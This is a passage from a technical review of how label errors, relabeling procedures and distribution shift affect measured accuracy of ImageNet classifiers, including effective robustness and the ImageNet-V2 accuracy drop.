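Models that depend less on ImageNet's own labels gain more from new ones. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found the same pattern on 625 of ImageNet's classes, where the chat model GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1.

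Some of the gain may come from the annotation process. The annotators could see suggestions from a caption-matching model and, in the second round, from chat models. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators reconsider pictures where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, the annotators adopted or added its answer about half the time. The suggestions were anonymous, and many were surely right, but they could still have biased the labels towards such models' answers.

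EVA-02's scores give more direct evidence that it has learned ImageNet's mistakes. By the counts above, a classifier that was always right could match at most 87.9% of the 50,000 original labels (1 − η). EVA-02 matches 90.7%, a sign that its errors are correlated with the errors in the labels. Its published scores also imply that it returns the original label for about 75% of the pictures with no valid class, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.4. Some of these pictures resemble their labelled class, as a domestic ferret resembles a black-footed ferret, which helps any model match the label. The rest of EVA-02's advantage probably comes from training on pictures with the same kinds of wrong label.

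### When careful relabelings disagree

ReaL and ReImageNet often differ on which labels are wrong. Guo compared the two relabelings and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of pictures. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of pictures according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. With these rates, two independent relabelings would agree on 77% of pictures, so the 86% overstates how closely they match. The figures imply that the original label is wrong according to both for about 6% of pictures, only ReImageNet for about 5%, and only ReaL for about 9%.

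Much of this comes from differences in procedure. Of the roughly 7,800 labels that are wrong under ReaL, 3,163 belong to pictures for which it accepted no label at all. Raters were supposed to answer yes only if they were 95% sure, so some of these labels may be right but hard to confirm. ReaL may also have missed some wrong labels, because it gave the original label a vote on animals and kept it without human review whenever six networks agreed with it. Those networks could share the original label's mistakes. ReImageNet's annotators also changed what some classes mean, so that "ear" is a correct label for a picture of corn even though it is wrong under the dictionary definition.

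The share of pictures with several labels varies even more, from 14.9% in ReaL to 33.3% in ReImageNet. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators to choose a label for each distinct object in 10,000 pictures and found a share of 21.6%, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites roughly 20%. The share depends partly on how small an object can be before annotators stop mentioning it.

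If the true label is the class that careful judges agree on, then for one recorded label in seven, the existing judges haven't settled whether it is right. These cases call for different responses. The sidewinder had a definite species, which somebody identified by tracing the photograph. Somebody has to choose a definition to decide whether a striped house cat is a "tiger cat" or a "tabby". When a mink's markings are hidden, there may be nothing more to learn from the picture, and the most accurate label is a set of possible classes or "unknown".

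Overall accuracy is almost the same under ReaL and ReImageNet. EVA-02 gets 91.39% under ReaL and 91.38% under ReImageNet, and GPT-5.4 gets 77.53% and 77.64%. Each score leaves out the pictures for which that relabelling has no valid label. Whether a model's answer for a particular picture counts as correct depends much more on the relabelling. ReaL gives 3,583 pictures a single label that differs from the original. EVA-02's answers are correct for 30% of these under ReaL and 71% under ReImageNet, which accepts more labels per picture. A tester who wants a model's average accuracy can therefore use either relabelling, but one who wants to know whether a particular failure was the model's fault may get opposite answers from the two.

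## Distribution shift and how its effect is measured

A classifier can lose accuracy because its test pictures come from an unfamiliar source, and correcting labels cannot recover that loss. The size of the loss is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on pictures from the training distribution P and its accuracy on pictures from another distribution Q. The tester also has to decide how much of the loss to blame on the classifier, which is harder than measuring it.

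### Covariate, label and concept shift

Pictures and labels have a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of the two. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each picture is, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given picture. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x | y) is how common each picture is within a given class. We assume for now that all labels are correct.

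| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A classifier trained on pandas in daylight gets pictures taken at night. A panda is still a panda. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | An X-ray classifier moves from a clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia to a ward where 30% do. Pneumonia looks the same in both. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | A medical guideline lowers the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130. A reading of 135 is now "high". |

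Label shift changes how common each class is but leaves P(x | y) fixed. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 90% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 5% of X-rays from other patients, both in a clinic where about 1% of patients have pneumonia and on a ward where about 30% do. A patient with the shadow has a 15% chance of pneumonia in the clinic and an 89% chance on the ward, so label shift changes P(y | x) too. However, the accuracy within each class stays the same. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects the shadow is right about 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 95% of the others in both places. Its overall accuracy falls from about 95% in the clinic to 93.5% on the ward because the mix of patients is different, and any larger fall needs another explanation.

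Li and colleagues' survey of text classifiers uses looser definitions, under which any change in P(x) is covariate shift and any change in P(y) is label shift. Real shifts often change several factors at once. For example, switching to images from a forest camera changes the lighting and probably also the proportion of pandas.

A change in labelling convention is hard to distinguish from label noise. Suppose the makers of a new test set label every striped house cat "tiger cat", while most are labelled "tabby" in the training set. This is concept shift by definition, since the same pictures now have different correct labels. But an evaluator sees only that predictions and labels disagree, which could also happen if the annotators were careless.

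If y is the recorded label, a change in P(y | x) can come from either a new labelling convention or labelling mistakes. For example, P(y | x) changes if annotators label 8% of leopards "jaguar" in the test set but none in the training set. Only the true label c(x) distinguishes the two cases, because a new convention changes it and a labelling mistake does not. An evaluator can therefore give careful judges the written class definitions for the new test set. If the judges agree with the labels, the convention has changed, and if they disagree, the labels are wrong. If nobody wrote the definitions down, there may be no correct answer about which case it is.

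### Response to the classifier

An attack also fits the definition of covariate shift if the altered pictures keep their classes. It differs from other covariate shifts because an attacker chooses the inputs in response to the particular classifier. The same difference separates the misspelt words from the move from film reviews to tweets.

An attack depends on the classifier h, so it produces a different distribution Q_h for each classifier. The makers of a natural test set fix its distribution Q before anybody runs the classifier. A tester can therefore collect a natural test set once and use it for many models, but has to attack each model separately.

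The same pictures can therefore be an attack on one classifier and a fixed shift for another. Suppose AutoAttack alters 10,000 pictures to fool network A, and a tester then shows them to network B. B may well misclassify some of them, but its score doesn't measure how well it would withstand an attack aimed at B. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they classify evaluation methods for text. They group adversarial examples carried over from another model with ordinary fixed datasets, and put attacks run against the model under test in a separate group.

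Whether anybody edited the pictures is a separate question:

| | Fixed in advance | Chosen in response to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | New photographs, sketches found on the web | The worst frame from a stretch of video |
| Edited pictures | Added noise, blur or fog | PGD, AutoAttack |

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes the video test in a comparison of 204 ImageNet models. The test takes a chosen video frame and up to ten frames on either side, all of which look alike to people, and scores each classifier on the frame it does worst on. Taori, Dave and colleagues count this as a natural shift because the frames are unmodified. By the criterion of response, however, it is a weak attack with about 20 frames to choose from. Adversarially trained networks did unusually well on it, although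 their robustness carried over poorly to most other natural shifts.

### Natural shifts and synthetic corruptions

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified pictures, and synthetic if somebody modified existing pictures to test robustness. These are the main natural-shift test sets for ImageNet models:

| Test set | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure | 1,000 |
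| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 113 shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Frames from videos | 30 broader classes |

ImageNet-A is unusual in the list because its makers chose the photographs in response to one classifier, but every model since has been tested on the same photographs. For CIFAR-10, the usual natural-shift sets are CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10.

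The best-known synthetic test set is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five strengths. These corruptions are precisely defined and easy to apply to any picture. They also provide a clean and a corrupted version of the same picture, which natural shifts normally don't. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* points out that accuracy alone hides much of what changes between the two versions. The drop in accuracy equals the share of pictures that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A drop of 6 points could mean that 6% of the pictures went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 20% went from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right.

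Corruptions are a poor substitute for natural shifts when measuring robustness. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, after controlling for ordinary accuracy. One of their networks was trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy on such pictures, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on the video test it lost 18 points, and the ordinary network lost 19.

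Corruption robustness is more closely related to robustness on some shifts. On ImageNet-R, the correlation between the two was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. Corruptions can also help predict which individual pictures a classifier will fail on. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal* ranked pictures by the probability a classifier gave the true class, averaged over several corruptions, and then tested the classifier on photographs of those pictures displayed on a screen. When the conditions for taking the photographs changed only mildly, the riskiest 20% of the pictures contained 67% of the failures, averaged over 44 classifiers, compared with 58% when the pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean versions.

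### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues show why ranking models by their accuracy on a shifted test set is unsatisfactory. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted set, but this may only be because it is a better model in general. They would call the first more robust, since it loses only 5 points. But the size of the drop is also unreliable, because it favours bad models, whose accuracy has little room to fall. *ControlledShifts* (2026) raises this objection to raw drops in trajectory prediction, so it also compares each model with a naive baseline on the shifted data.

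For their own measure, Taori and colleagues work out how accurate a model *should* be on the shifted set, given its accuracy on the original one:

1. Take many standard models, meaning models trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without any special method for robustness. They had 78.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on both test sets, using only the classes that the two have in common.
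3. Convert every accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This is also called a logit, but it has nothing to do with the scores that a network gives its classes. The models lie closer to a straight line on this scale.
4. Fit a line with slope w and intercept b, and convert its predictions back into accuracies. The result is the baseline function β.
5. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual one:

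ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_original)

The number ρ is the model's effective robustness. It is zero for a model that does exactly as well as its original accuracy predicts.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy.

| Original accuracy | Odds | Half the odds | Predicted accuracy β | Drop in points | Share of accuracy kept |
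|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 5.3% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 16.7 | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 13.3 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 8.2 | 91% |

The model that fell from 80% to 75% has ρ = 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. The one that fell from 90% to 76% has ρ = 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

All four models in the table have an effective robustness of zero, yet their raw drops range from 4.7 to 16.7 points, and the least accurate model has the smallest drop. Dividing shifted accuracy by original accuracy doesn't fix this, because the ratio rises steadily with original accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) calls that ratio "effective robustness" and notes that it can disagree with Taori's measure when the models differ in original accuracy. A model that falls from 50% to 40% keeps 80% of its accuracy, a smaller share than the 90% model in the table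 keeps, but its ρ is higher, at +6.7. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

On real data, the line fits some shifts very well. Among the standard models, original accuracy explains nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet, and 83% on YTBB-Robust, a second video set whose classes match ImageNet's less well. Few models rise far above the line. The line predicts that EfficientNet-L2, which was also trained on 300 million extra images, would lose 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2. It lost 7.5, so its ρ is 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images has a ρ of −0.23. On the smaller test sets, values of this size are hard to distinguish from sampling error. ImageNet-Vid-Robust, for example, has 1,109 images, so at 80% accuracy the sampling error is more than 2 points either way.

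A model with a high ρ can also be inaccurate. One ResNet-50 trained on blurred images has a ρ of 1.3 on ImageNet-V2, slightly higher than EfficientNet-L2's, but its original accuracy is 31.9%, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a robustness method is applied to the same model, and they want both numbers to be positive.

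### When the baseline moves

Effective robustness is a distance from a line, so it depends on which models and which test set define the line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet as the original test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. Changing only the original test set, to one from YFCC, made the ImageNet models look more robust instead.

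A model does relatively badly on an "original" test set that doesn't match its training data. This lowers the accuracy that the line predicts for it under shift, so its actual accuracy looks impressive by comparison.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two original accuracies, one for each training source, which means fitting a plane instead of a line. They tested this on ImageNet models and on CLIP models trained on part of LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. When they used only ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models averaged 5.96 points above the common line and the ImageNet models 5.05 points below it. When they used both accuracies, the two averages were nearly zero. For ImageNet-R, the r² of the fit rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

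They conclude that these CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. That is right under their definition, but CLIP is still better at sketches, and the plane only suggests that its training data account for this. If LAION contains many sketches, a LAION test set contains them too, so accuracy on it is partly a measure of accuracy on sketches. Controlling for it then removes an advantage that a user of the model might care about. The labels are also a problem, because software assigned them to the YFCC and LAION test pictures by matching captions with class names, and any label noise this causes affects the baseline.

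The line can even slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images from an existing dataset whose makers had linked the labels to geographic regions. For some of the networks, they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among the networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher original accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted set. Their explanation is that a network can only memorise a wrong label by using features that are irrelevant to the class, and a shift disturbs those features. The relation stayed positive when there was no label noise, and also when the networks had not fully memorised the noisy labels. ImageNet has far less label noise than this, so β is still usable, though the result is a reason to plot the models before trusting it.

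### Models trained on web-scale data

A test set is shifted only relative to some training data. A test set of sketches is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, where at least 0.4% of the training pictures are renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a version of LAION without near-duplicates contains at least 7.9% renditions, or about 16 million pictures.

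They then compared two CLIP models, one trained on 57 million LAION pictures that a filter had identified as natural and the other on 57 million random LAION pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, because sets such as ImageNet-R contained some ordinary photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
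| 57 million random | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A CLIP model trained on natural pictures, without renditions, loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, it has the same effective robustness as the other models. So much of CLIP's apparent robustness to sketches comes from seeing that style in training, but something else about web data, perhaps the variety of its photographs, helps with shifts between photographs.

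*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites experiments in which training on a random subset of the same data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data alone does not explain effective robustness. Which data are best depends on the shift. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six sources of captioned images and found that training on Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while training on RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. A single robustness score averages over such differences.

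*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that language in the training data matters too. Models trained on pictures with text take 14 of the top 15 places for raw accuracy under shift. The best of them reaches 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a similarly large collection without text. This is decent evidence that the size of the collection isn't the only cause. But two collections of similar size can contain very different pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the pictures.

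Synthetic tests have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures in LAION with the kinds of noise, blur and compression that ImageNet-C adds. They built a replacement, LAION-C, from six distortions that should be very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Measured with a CLIP model's features, the new pictures are farther from LAION than ImageNet-C's are (a distance of about 70, compared with 40). Web-trained models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, and the best models match or beat the best of 19 human volunteers.

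This makes LAION-C a better test of unfamiliar input, but a distortion that is missing from billions of web images is also unlikely to occur in deployment. Corruption scores poorly predicted robustness to natural shifts even when the corruptions were realistic.

For many current models, the tester doesn't know what the training data were. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this information and so can't directly handle models with private training data. A tester can still measure such a model's accuracy on sketches or night photographs. But without the training data, the tester can't tell whether a high score means that the model generalizes to new kinds of images or that it was trained on similar ones.

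## How much of an accuracy drop on a new test set comes from its labels

A classifier may score lower on a new test set because the images are less familiar. The builders' choices about which images to keep and how to label them can also lower the score. The best-studied case is ImageNet-V2, a remake of ImageNet's validation set. Its builders tried hard to avoid any distribution shift, yet models typically lose more than ten points on it.

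### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of evaluation on the same pictures had inflated the scores. They built a new test set by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's, then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and selected the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture.

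A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. If seven out of ten tick a picture for "goldfish", its selection frequency is 0.7. A low value can mean that the label is wrong, that the fish is small or half hidden, or that some workers were careless. Recht and colleagues also mixed original validation pictures into the grids to measure their selection frequency, which averaged 0.71.

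They built three test sets, each with ten pictures per class, from the same pool of candidates and removed any wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures' selection frequencies, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
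| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Researchers usually use "ImageNet-V2" to mean the set with matched frequencies. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original pictures to 72.2% on this set, and most others lost 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is at most about one point either way.

Average accuracy differs by up to 14 points across the three sets, although their pictures come from one source and passed the same check for wrong labels. Models therefore seem to do worse or slightly better on new pictures depending on how much agreement among workers the makers required.

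### An overused test set or harder pictures

Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let P and Q be the distributions they come from. Writing A for accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(Q)] + [A(Q) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much developers have inflated the score by tuning their models on S. The middle one is the distribution gap, and the last is sampling error.

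One model's scores aren't enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models come from more tuning on the same pictures. If that tuning had inflated their scores, part of their gains should have disappeared on the new set. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures are slightly harder, but concede that this test couldn't have detected inflation of the same size in every model.

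They also give a simple model of how harder pictures could produce such regular drops. Every picture has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ then lowers every classifier's score by the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). The published scores come close to this. On that scale, the best model dropped by 0.36, AlexNet (2012) by 0.31 (from 56.5% to 44.0%), and the weakest classifier in the published summary by 0.32 (from 35.1% to 24.1%). One small increase in difficulty therefore roughly accounts for the drops across the whole range of classifiers, but this model of difficulty doesn't explain what makes the pictures harder.

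### Matching on a noisy measurement

The new pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original ones (0.73 against 0.71), so by that measure they should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace this puzzle to how the pictures were matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would tick a picture, and matching on that estimate introduces a bias.

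As an invented example, suppose there are only two kinds of picture: clear ones, which 90% of all workers would tick, and doubtful ones, which 50% would tick. ImageNet's makers have already filtered their pictures, so 800 out of 1,000 are clear. The new candidates from Flickr are unfiltered, so only 200 out of 1,000 are clear. Ten workers judge each picture, and we match pictures that got exactly eight ticks.

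| Pictures with eight ticks out of ten | From ImageNet | From Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 155 | 39 |
| Doubtful | 9 | 35 |
| Selection frequency in the first poll | 80% | 80% |
| Expected selection frequency in a second poll | 88% | 71% |

A doubtful picture gets eight ticks only by luck, but Flickr has so many doubtful pictures that they make up nearly half of its matched ones. In a second poll, their share of ticks falls back towards 50% through regression to the mean. If a classifier is right about 95% of clear pictures and 60% of doubtful ones in both sets, it scores 93% on the matched ImageNet pictures and 78% on the matched Flickr ones. The 15-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of doubtful pictures in the Flickr set.

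More workers would reduce the bias. If 32 out of 40 workers had ticked a Flickr picture, which is still 80%, the chance that it was clear would be 99%. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a smoother version of this example, in which the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the parameters are α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet, then a share n/(n + α + β) of the set matched with n workers is distributed like ImageNet, and the rest like unfiltered Flickr. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is still distributed like unfiltered Flickr.

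They then polled 40 new workers about every ImageNet-V2 picture and a sample of ImageNet's. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the ImageNet-V2 pictures, so the new set went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages are well above the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. Since that change could have affected the comparison, they also looked for the bias in the original votes. They redid the matching with five of the ten votes per picture and checked the result against the other five. The votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency by two to three points.

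To estimate how much of the accuracy drop this explains, they asked how models would score on ImageNet-V2 if its selection frequencies really matched ImageNet's:

1. They grouped the ImageNet-V2 pictures by their new selection frequency, measured each model's accuracy in every group, and averaged the groups in ImageNet's proportions. The drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7.
2. Forty votes are still a noisy measurement, so this estimate has a smaller dose of the same bias. They estimated the remaining bias from how the result changes when one worker's votes are left out. Correcting for it gave 4.6 points.
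3. As an alternative to the second step, they fitted smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, allowing for the noise in a poll of 40. This gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

By the last estimate, about 8.1 of the 11.7 points are associated with the difference in selection frequency. This is consistent with the claim that the new pictures are harder, and it explains how harder pictures got into a set that its makers had designed to be equally hard. The estimate doesn't separate hard pictures from mislabeled ones, because both have low selection frequencies.

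The correction also weakens one of the earlier arguments. After the correction, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNet-V2. There is still no sign of inflated scores, but the result no longer shows that later models lose less accuracy than earlier ones.

Engstrom and colleagues think part of the remaining 3.6 points may also be bias. Their calculation ignores differences between workers, some of whom tick nearly everything and others hardly anything. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. ImageNet's pictures satisfied both the original workers and the new ones, while ImageNet-V2's only had to satisfy the new ones.

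### Pictures with several valid labels

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. If more of the new pictures show several objects from the class list, a model will more often name a valid object that isn't the recorded one. They estimate that about 16% of ImageNet pictures and about 48% of ImageNet-V2 pictures have several valid labels, based on ReaL's labels for ImageNet and their own earlier relabelling of ImageNet-V2.

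They tested 315 models with a metric they call variable top-k. For each picture, k is the number of valid labels, and the evaluator compares those labels with the model's k highest-ranked classes. Suppose a picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, and a model ranks "monitor", "desk" and "mouse" highest. Then k is 3, and the model has found two of the three labels. They group pictures by number of labels, average their accuracy within each group, and then average the groups with equal weight to get a single score, called average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA).

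| Metric | What earns credit | Drop on ImageNet-V2 across models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | The top answer is the recorded label | about 6 to 14 |
| ReaL accuracy | The top answer is any valid label | 0 to 11 |
| ASMA | The top k answers match the k valid labels | 0 to 6 |

Anzaku and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the models do as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, or even better. Only 78 of the 315 models lose less than one point in ReaL accuracy, and only four do in ASMA. When pictures are grouped by their number of labels, the typical top-k score is still lower on ImageNet-V2 in most groups.

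The smaller drops are also hard to interpret, because the metrics measure different abilities. Ordinary accuracy depends on naming the object the labeller had in mind, and ReaL accuracy on naming any listed object. ASMA depends on ranking *all* the listed objects above everything else, which these models were not trained to do. It also gives each label count equal weight, so pictures with one label, which make up 84% of the ImageNet pictures in the comparison, count no more than the 161 pictures with five. A drop in ASMA could therefore be small because models find long lists of objects about equally hard in both sets, even if they are worse at recognising a single object in the new set.

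The published definition of ASMA counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, including those the model correctly leaves out. A model that missed all three objects in a picture and named three wrong ones would disagree on only six classes and score 99.4%. The best model scores 74.5% on another test set in the same paper, so the calculation must have been stricter than the formula, and it is unclear exactly what fell by 0 to 6 points.

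More importantly, the two sets of labels come from different procedures. When the *same* ImageNet pictures were relabelled in different ways, the share with several valid labels ranged from 11% to 33%, so much of the gap between 16% and 48% could come from the annotators. If the ImageNet-V2 annotators were more willing to add labels, ReaL accuracy is also more lenient on that set, which by itself would shrink the accuracy drop.

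### The same labels and the same people for both sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), who included all four makers of ImageNet-V2, avoided this problem in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by relabelling both sets in the same way. They collected every answer that 72 models had given for 40,683 pictures, and three of the researchers judged each distinct answer right or wrong. According to Anzaku and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 pictures from each set, 30.0% of the ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures had several valid labels. That difference could lower a model's accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if the model got all the additional multi-label pictures wrong.

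Five of the researchers then trained for the task and classified 1,000 pictures from each set, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp, a larger network | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
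| Five trained people | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | −0.5 to 0.9 |

All the models lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy, while no person's accuracy changed by as much as one point. If wrong or missing labels had caused the models' remaining drop, they should have lowered the people's accuracy too.

The human comparison has some weaknesses. Three of the five people tested had helped write the labels, although they waited six months before the test. All five reviewed the labels again afterwards. With 1,000 pictures per set, each human score is uncertain by one or two points. But the two people who had not seen the pictures before also lost less than one point, and the models' drops are several times larger.

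Training probably explains why this result differs from what the lower selection frequencies measured by Engstrom and colleagues could suggest, which is that people find the new pictures harder. Shankar and colleagues practised on difficult groups of classes and wrote a 400-page guide to telling them apart, whereas crowd workers got a definition and a link to Wikipedia. An untrained worker may be unsure about a picture of an unusual dog breed even when it has one clear answer. The noisy matching would then explain why ImageNet-V2 has more of these pictures, but the failures on them would still be the models' errors.

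CIFAR-10 is a useful comparison because few of its labels are wrong. Recht and colleagues also built a new test set of 2,000 pictures for it, and models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. People were about as accurate on the new pictures as on the original ones, even on those that were hardest for the models.

### Label errors in ImageNet's successors

Neither ImageNet-V2 nor the other test sets that borrow ImageNet's classes have had a relabelling as thorough as ReImageNet, the fresh annotation of ImageNet's validation pictures. Volkov and colleagues therefore estimated the number of wrong labels in six of these sets from the answers of two models. They chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches pictures with captions, because the two tend to make different mistakes. For ImageNet-V2, the calculation goes like this:

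1. On ImageNet, take the pictures for which both models give the same answer. That answer is wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by ReImageNet's labels.
2. On ImageNet-V2, the models agree on 6,801 of the 10,000 pictures. Their shared answer differs from the recorded label on 11.15% of these, or 758 pictures.
3. Assume that the shared answer is wrong as often as it was on ImageNet. That accounts for 4.74% of the 6,801, or 322 pictures.
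4. Count the other 436 as wrong labels.

| Test set | Pictures | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal, photographs of animals | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since the method ignores every picture on which the models disagree. But they are lower bounds only if the assumption in the third step holds, and it may not, because models find these test sets harder. If the two models' shared answer were wrong on 6.74% of the ImageNet-V2 pictures instead of 4.74%, the estimate would fall from 436 to 300. The assumption is especially doubtful for sketches and other renditions, because both models do two to four points worse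 on the renditions within ImageNet itself. It is also doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected photographs that had fooled a network.

The method also treats the old and new labels differently. ReImageNet counts any listed object in the picture as correct, while the successor sets mostly record a single label. If a picture labelled "desk" also contains a monitor and both models answer "monitor", their answer is counted as correct on ImageNet but as evidence of a wrong label on ImageNet-V2. So some of the 436 labels are probably incomplete rather than wrong. For the same reason, the figures don't establish Volkov and colleagues' suggestion that the successor sets have amplified ImageNet's errors. Testing that would require the same comparison with ImageNet's *original* labels.

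These errors don't explain the accuracy drop either. Wrong labels can cause a drop only if they lower accuracy more on the new set than on the old one, and about 12% of ImageNet's own labels are wrong. Better labels could even cause a drop. EVA-02 has apparently learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. If hand-checking removed such mistakes from ImageNet-V2, a model like EVA-02 would lose the points it had gained on ImageNet by repeating them.

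### What can be put down to shift

The shares of the 11.7-point drop attributed to each explanation overlap, so it would be wrong to subtract them all and call the remainder distribution shift. For example, a worker may leave a picture unticked because the labelled object is one of many, and a model may name another object in the same picture. That picture contributes both to the 8.1 points associated with selection frequency and to the points a model regains when any valid label counts.

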